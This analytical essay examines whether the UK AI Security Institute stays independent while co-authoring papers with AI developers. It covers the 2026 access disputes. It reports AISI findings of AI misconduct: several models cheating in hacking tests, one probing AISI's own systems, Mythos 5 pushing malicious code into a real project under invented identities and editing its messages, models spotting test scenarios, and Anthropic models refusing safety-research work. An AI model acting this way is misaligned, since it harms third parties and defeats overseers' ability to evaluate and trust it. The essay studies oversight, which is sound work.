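AISI does not always get access to new models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and AISI was not among them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes this as the first time AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

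Nobody has publicly established whether Anthropic or the American government made this decision. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for it, but they had no confirmation, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the same Financial Times report on the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika. Anthropic declined to comment. It had said the week before that it was working with the American government to widen access in the United States and abroad.

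The suspicion was reasonable, because in June the American government had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Minval Politika reports that the controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including employees of American AI companies. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month, but at first restored Mythos 5 only to a group of approved American organisations. If Minval Politika is right, a similar rule could bar a foreign researcher at Anthropic from using the company's own models, so a joint paper could lose an author even if AISI needed no access.

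On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Politico did not name its sources, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

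The official's statement is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. One explanation is that the policy only requires American testers to go first, and that both governments had time to test Astra. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes de Zoete as writing that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent big jumps in capability. This is true of Astra, but Anthropic was presenting Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the subjects AISI cares about most.

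The British government spent the following weeks lobbying. On 12 October LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cited a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position. LBC also said that the American request had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but the other reports do not establish it, and Anthropic had launched the model three weeks before anyone reported the request.

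In a speech at Imperial College London the same day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said ministers had worked with the American government and the companies "to retain access". The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned Anthropic and OpenAI, so his speech doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. In remarks reported by The Indian Express, he was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

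### Which joint work a cut-off would stop

An American review that only delays AISI's access to a model would do little harm to joint papers, because a paper takes months and the researchers can usually wait a few weeks. It would do much more harm to testing before release, because the model may be on sale by the time AISI receives it.

A complete ban on giving AISI new models would stop some kinds of joint work, but it would have had little effect on the five joint papers so far. The debate paper is mathematics, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* is an argument about policy. Rando trained models specifically for the poisoning study, and AISI needed only the results. The paper on control monitoring relies mainly on what Google DeepMind's staff know about their own systems. The sandbagging study had one Anthropic author, and AISI could probably have finished it without him.

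Work on a company's newest model would stop if the company withheld it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that on 23 October AISI and Anthropic published a joint review of a July cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Investigating such an incident properly requires running the model again. The review shows that the two organisations kept working together during the dispute, though on an older model than the one Anthropic had withheld.

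Much of the research that AISI and Google DeepMind planned in their December 2025 agreement would be at risk too. Researchers need a current model's full written reasoning to study whether it reliably shows how the model reaches its answers, and developers often hide that reasoning from ordinary customers. AISI could buy access to any model on public sale, though not to Mythos 5.1, and test it as a customer would, but with the company's safeguards switched on.

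Pretraining experiments like the poisoning study are a less certain case. The September request concerned finished models, so Anthropic's staff could still have trained small models for a joint paper and sent AISI the results. A broader rule that also covered training methods could stop this. AISI would then have to use public machines and find another partner to do the pretraining. Pretraining this way seems feasible up to about 13B parameters, based on the compute estimate.

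A binding contract in which Anthropic promised AISI access would not solve the problem either, because the company would still have to obey American export controls, and the American government would not be a party to the contract.

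## Writing papers with a company while testing its models

AISI needs the developers' cooperation to test their models before release, and some AISI staff who test the models also write papers with the developers' researchers. Whether this compromises AISI's independence depends on which kind of independence is meant.

An evaluator has independence of judgement if it reaches and publishes the same conclusion about a model as it would with no connection to the developer. It has independence of resources if it can do the work without money, models, tools or staff that the developer could withhold. It has independence of appearance if a well-informed outsider has no reason to doubt its judgement. Accountants similarly distinguish an auditor's state of mind from how the auditor's position looks to others.

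A joint paper can weaken one kind of independence without affecting the others. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists six AISI staff and 23 developer employees as authors, which might make a sceptical reader question AISI's independence, but writing it didn't require a company's computers. AISI did rely on Anthropic's resources for the largest experiment in the poisoning study, but that dependence ended with the study, because AISI doesn't need those 72 models to test Claude. A loss of independent judgement is much harder to see, because a tester who hopes to write another paper with a company could leave a harsh sentence out of a report without giving readers any reason to suspect it.

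The government and the companies call AISI's work independent. In a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, stressed the importance of "independent evaluation". Anthropic's post about its work with AISI and its American counterpart, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, refers to "independent external experts". Both seem to mean that AISI is not part of the company it tests, which is true but a much weaker claim than independence in any of the three senses.

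### How far the two jobs overlap

Xander Davies, who led the poisoning project with Robert Kirk, also leads AISI's red team, which attacks the partners' models.

The overlap is clearest in AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a post of 26 November 2025 about tests of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Alexandra Souly, Kirk, Jacob Merizian, Abby D'Cruz and Davies wrote the post. Three of them had published the poisoning paper with Anthropic seven weeks earlier. AISI describes the tests as part of its "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic".

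The overlap is less clear in other reports. Davies and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote three of the five joint papers, are among the many people named at the front of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across its model tests since 2023. Jerome Wynne, whom Souly and colleagues thank in the poisoning paper for his insights, is also named there. The list doesn't show what each person did. On its research blog, AISI uses the same label, "Red Team", for the poisoning study, the November tests and several later reports on the partners' models.

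AISI's posts about this work include no rule on whether someone who has written with a company may test its models, though there may be an internal one. AISI's leaders have at least taken financial conflicts seriously. The Indian Express reports that Ian Hogarth, the chair, sold his Anthropic stake to avoid a conflict of interest. This was an expensive decision, since the company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Selling shares ends a financial tie, but researchers can't undo having co-authored a paper, though that is a weaker tie.

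### How the November tests were done

In the November tests, the model played an AI research assistant at a frontier developer. AISI gave it safety work, such as writing training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself, and looked for signs that it was doing the work badly on purpose. The full report also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.

The tests depended on Anthropic in several ways. The researchers built them on Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the user and simulate the computer's responses. AISI's staff also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the researchers compared the tests with logs of that real work. Anthropic could not have withdrawn Petri because it is open source, but it could have refused to provide the unreleased model or the full written reasoning of its models. AISI did not have GPT-5's full reasoning,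 so it could see less of what the OpenAI model was doing.

The main finding, that no model sabotaged the research, depends partly on human judgement. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as possible sabotage. People reviewed a subset of these and judged them all to be false alarms, usually because the model had a reasonable justification for its actions. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out sabotage. They don't identify the reviewers, but goodwill towards Anthropic would be most likely to affect the result at this step.

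The rest of the report includes findings unfavourable to Anthropic. Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and the unreleased Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, while GPT-5 rarely did. Sonnet 4.5 even declined to help format descriptions of the sabotage scenarios for the report. When asked, the Anthropic models could also distinguish these scenarios from ordinary work, and the researchers warn that a model might misbehave only when confident that nobody would catch it.

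### The argument that the roles conflict

There is a reasonable argument that writing papers with a company puts AISI staff's judgement about its models at risk, though each step is weaker than it looks. The argument is that co-authors gain from each other's goodwill, that someone who tests a company's model must be willing to lose that company's goodwill, and that some of AISI's staff do both.

The goodwill co-authors gain comes mostly from other researchers. Javier Rando's opinion of Souly, for example, doesn't decide whether AISI may test the next Claude. AISI has no power to demand access, as the 2026 dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed, so it would need the companies' goodwill even if it had never written a paper with them. Ending the joint papers would therefore remove little of its incentive to keep that goodwill.

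Testers often keep a company's goodwill by finding faults, because the company would rather hear about a weakness from AISI than from a criminal. Anthropic writes that the findings of AISI and its American counterpart helped it strengthen its safeguards, and Davies told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". This argument works for private criticism, but goodwill is more likely to suffer when AISI publishes an embarrassing result or advises ministers that a model is dangerous. The two purposes given in AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers secure their systems, can then conflict.

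Some people both write papers with a company and test its models, but this can be confirmed from the author lists only for three members of one team and one company. Outsiders can't easily check the rest, because AISI published its 2026 posts on cheating and on unsanctioned actions without naming their authors.

The best defence of the overlap is that working with developers gives testers knowledge they could not get otherwise. AISI did not need a joint paper to get access to unreleased prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. OpenAI provided these through a testing arrangement. The poisoning paper is public, so any tester can read its results. Co-authorship adds the practical knowledge that people pick up by working together, such as which problems a company's engineers already worry about. This is probably valuable, but it is hard to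 say how much of it AISI would lose if different people did the testing.

Even if every step were sound, the argument would show only that AISI's judgement is at risk. Finding out whether the joint work has affected that judgement requires looking at what AISI published afterwards.

### Cheating and unsanctioned actions

AISI's July 2026 post *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. AISI counted an action as cheating if the model used it as a shortcut to the goal and it was either forbidden or outside the scope of the task. Examples include searching the internet for the answer and attacking the software that ran the test. All five models tried to cheat. AISI used an automated monitor to detect cheating, which may have missed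 some attempts, so the reported cheating rates are lower bounds. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

The August findings were more serious. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, invented several identities to press a maintainer (someone who looks after the code) to approve it, and edited its earlier messages when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

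The table's August figures are AISI's counts. The July figures are rates from *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), based on 475 runs per model. The count of 9 runs for Mythos 5 is the 10 affected runs minus the one that involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Developer | July report: runs with attempted cheating | August report: runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
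| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, 9.1%; Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | Claude Mythos 5, 9 of 43 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, 14.1%; GPT-5.5, 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 of 35 |

In the July figures, both Anthropic models cheated less than all three OpenAI models, which might look as if AISI were protecting Anthropic, its co-author on the poisoning study. Unequal access is unlikely to explain the gap. AISI lacked the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which would more likely cause the monitor to miss cheating by those models than to flag cheating that didn't happen. The August figures point away from favouritism, since AISI named Mythos 5 as the main culprit. But one agent took most of the actions, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so the 9 runs are not independent evidence about the model.

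### Why these findings do not settle the question

These reports are good evidence that AISI will publish results its partners dislike. The July cheating study also came from people close to the joint work, since AISI lists it under its red team. The August report is not listed there, so it is better evidence about the institute as a whole than about Davies and his colleagues.

The July finding did the partners little harm, because every model cheated and no company could use the result against a rival. AISI also left one model unnamed. In a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, this model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, setting off a security alert. There may be a good reason not to name it, but readers can't tell whether AISI was partly trying to spare the developer embarrassment.

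In August AISI had little chance to keep the matter quiet, because someone had already challenged the malicious code in public and AISI had to contact GitHub, where the code appeared, as well as other people affected. AISI also had its own reputation to think about. It admitted that it had given the agents open internet access without monitoring designed to catch such behaviour, and that errors in the instructions made the task seem impossible in some runs. These admissions embarrass AISI, but they also reduce the blame on the companies. They seem fair, but a biased evaluator might have made many of the same admissions.

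The partners also did not react as if AISI had wronged them. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was working closely with AISI and carrying out its own investigation. OpenAI said both of its agent's unapproved actions involved using the internet in ways the instructions prohibited. A report that a model is inventive and persistent may even appeal to some customers.

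In October, AISI and Anthropic published a joint review of the July test. The review raises the question of independence more directly than the poisoning paper does, because the company helped write an account of its own model's misconduct. AISI had said in August that it also intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, though the two were still deciding its scope.

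The strongest evidence that AISI judges models independently is probably a report from 28 September. AISI's red team found that, in simulations, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI published this during the dispute over its access to new models, when an evaluator worried about goodwill would have had good reason to wait. But OpenAI's only joint paper with AISI is the position paper on written reasoning, so the case doesn't show whether close research work affects AISI's judgement.

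### A comparison that would test the argument

It isn't enough to compare AISI's findings about partners with its findings about other companies, since the partners' models may really behave better or worse. A fairer test would have an outside group judge the same runs. Let a be the share of runs that AISI marks as misconduct and r the share that the outside group marks, with P for partners and N for non-partners. The extra leniency or severity towards partners is

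B = (a_P − r_P) − (a_N − r_N).

As an invented example, suppose AISI finds misconduct in 8% of partners' runs and the outside group finds it in 11%, while for non-partners the figures are 12% and 13%. AISI is then three points more lenient than the outside group towards partners and one point more lenient towards non-partners, so B is −2 points. A narrower definition of misconduct at AISI may explain the one-point difference, but it would not explain the additional two points for partners.

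With 475 runs per group, two percentage points is nine or ten runs, so a few debatable cases could decide the result. The outside group would also need to work without knowing which company made each model, which is hard to arrange because models have recognisable styles. It might be better to look only at runs where a person overruled an automated grader, as in November, because there are fewer of them and they involve the most judgement.

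It would also be hard to find suitable companies that aren't partners. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trails the leading closed American models in hacking ability. That result can't be compared with the July results on cheating. Even in a test of cheating, British officials might judge a Chinese company more harshly for reasons unrelated to partnership. Google DeepMind would be a useful partner to add to the comparison. Its staff co-wrote three of the five joint papers, but the July study didn't include any of its models among the five tested.

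This comparison would still miss any bias in what AISI chooses to publish. The Indian Express reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. If the findings most damaging to partners stayed private, the published findings could each be fair but give too favorable a picture overall. To check for this bias, an outside reviewer would need a list of all the tests AISI had run, including those it never reported.

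### What proposals for AI auditing ask of evaluators

Some researchers want specialist firms and non-profits to audit AI companies, much as accountants audit their finances. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want these auditors to have secure access to confidential information, including model internals, training processes and staff interviews. They therefore accept that a good evaluator has to get close to the company, and they try to protect its independence with rules. In their summary they call for:

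- compulsory disclosure of financial relationships between auditor and company;
- standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor;
- cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction;
- urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

AISI does well on payment because the government funds it. It would do badly on cooling-off periods because it recruits from the developers, and a long wait would have kept some of its senior staff out of testing. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free from political influence, which is difficult for a government body. However, they designed their proposal for private auditors, partly so that society would not have to rely entirely on governments.

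Their summary doesn't list co-authorship among the ties that need a rule. They have some experience of it, since they include Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the poisoning study, and several METR staff. Research funders commonly bar scientists from judging proposals by recent co-authors, and a similar rule would be easy to adopt. But any cooling-off period longer than seven weeks would have excluded Souly, Kirk and Davies from the November tests. They are among the people at AISI who know most about the subject, so the rule could make the tests worse.

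AISI could instead let co-authors design and run the tests but ask a colleague with no recent papers with the company to settle disputed results. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting companies correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. AISI could also disclose recent joint papers at the top of each evaluation, as RAND did with its authors' business interests. The November post names its authors, but readers have to compare that list with the poisoning paper's to learn that three of them had just published with Anthropic.
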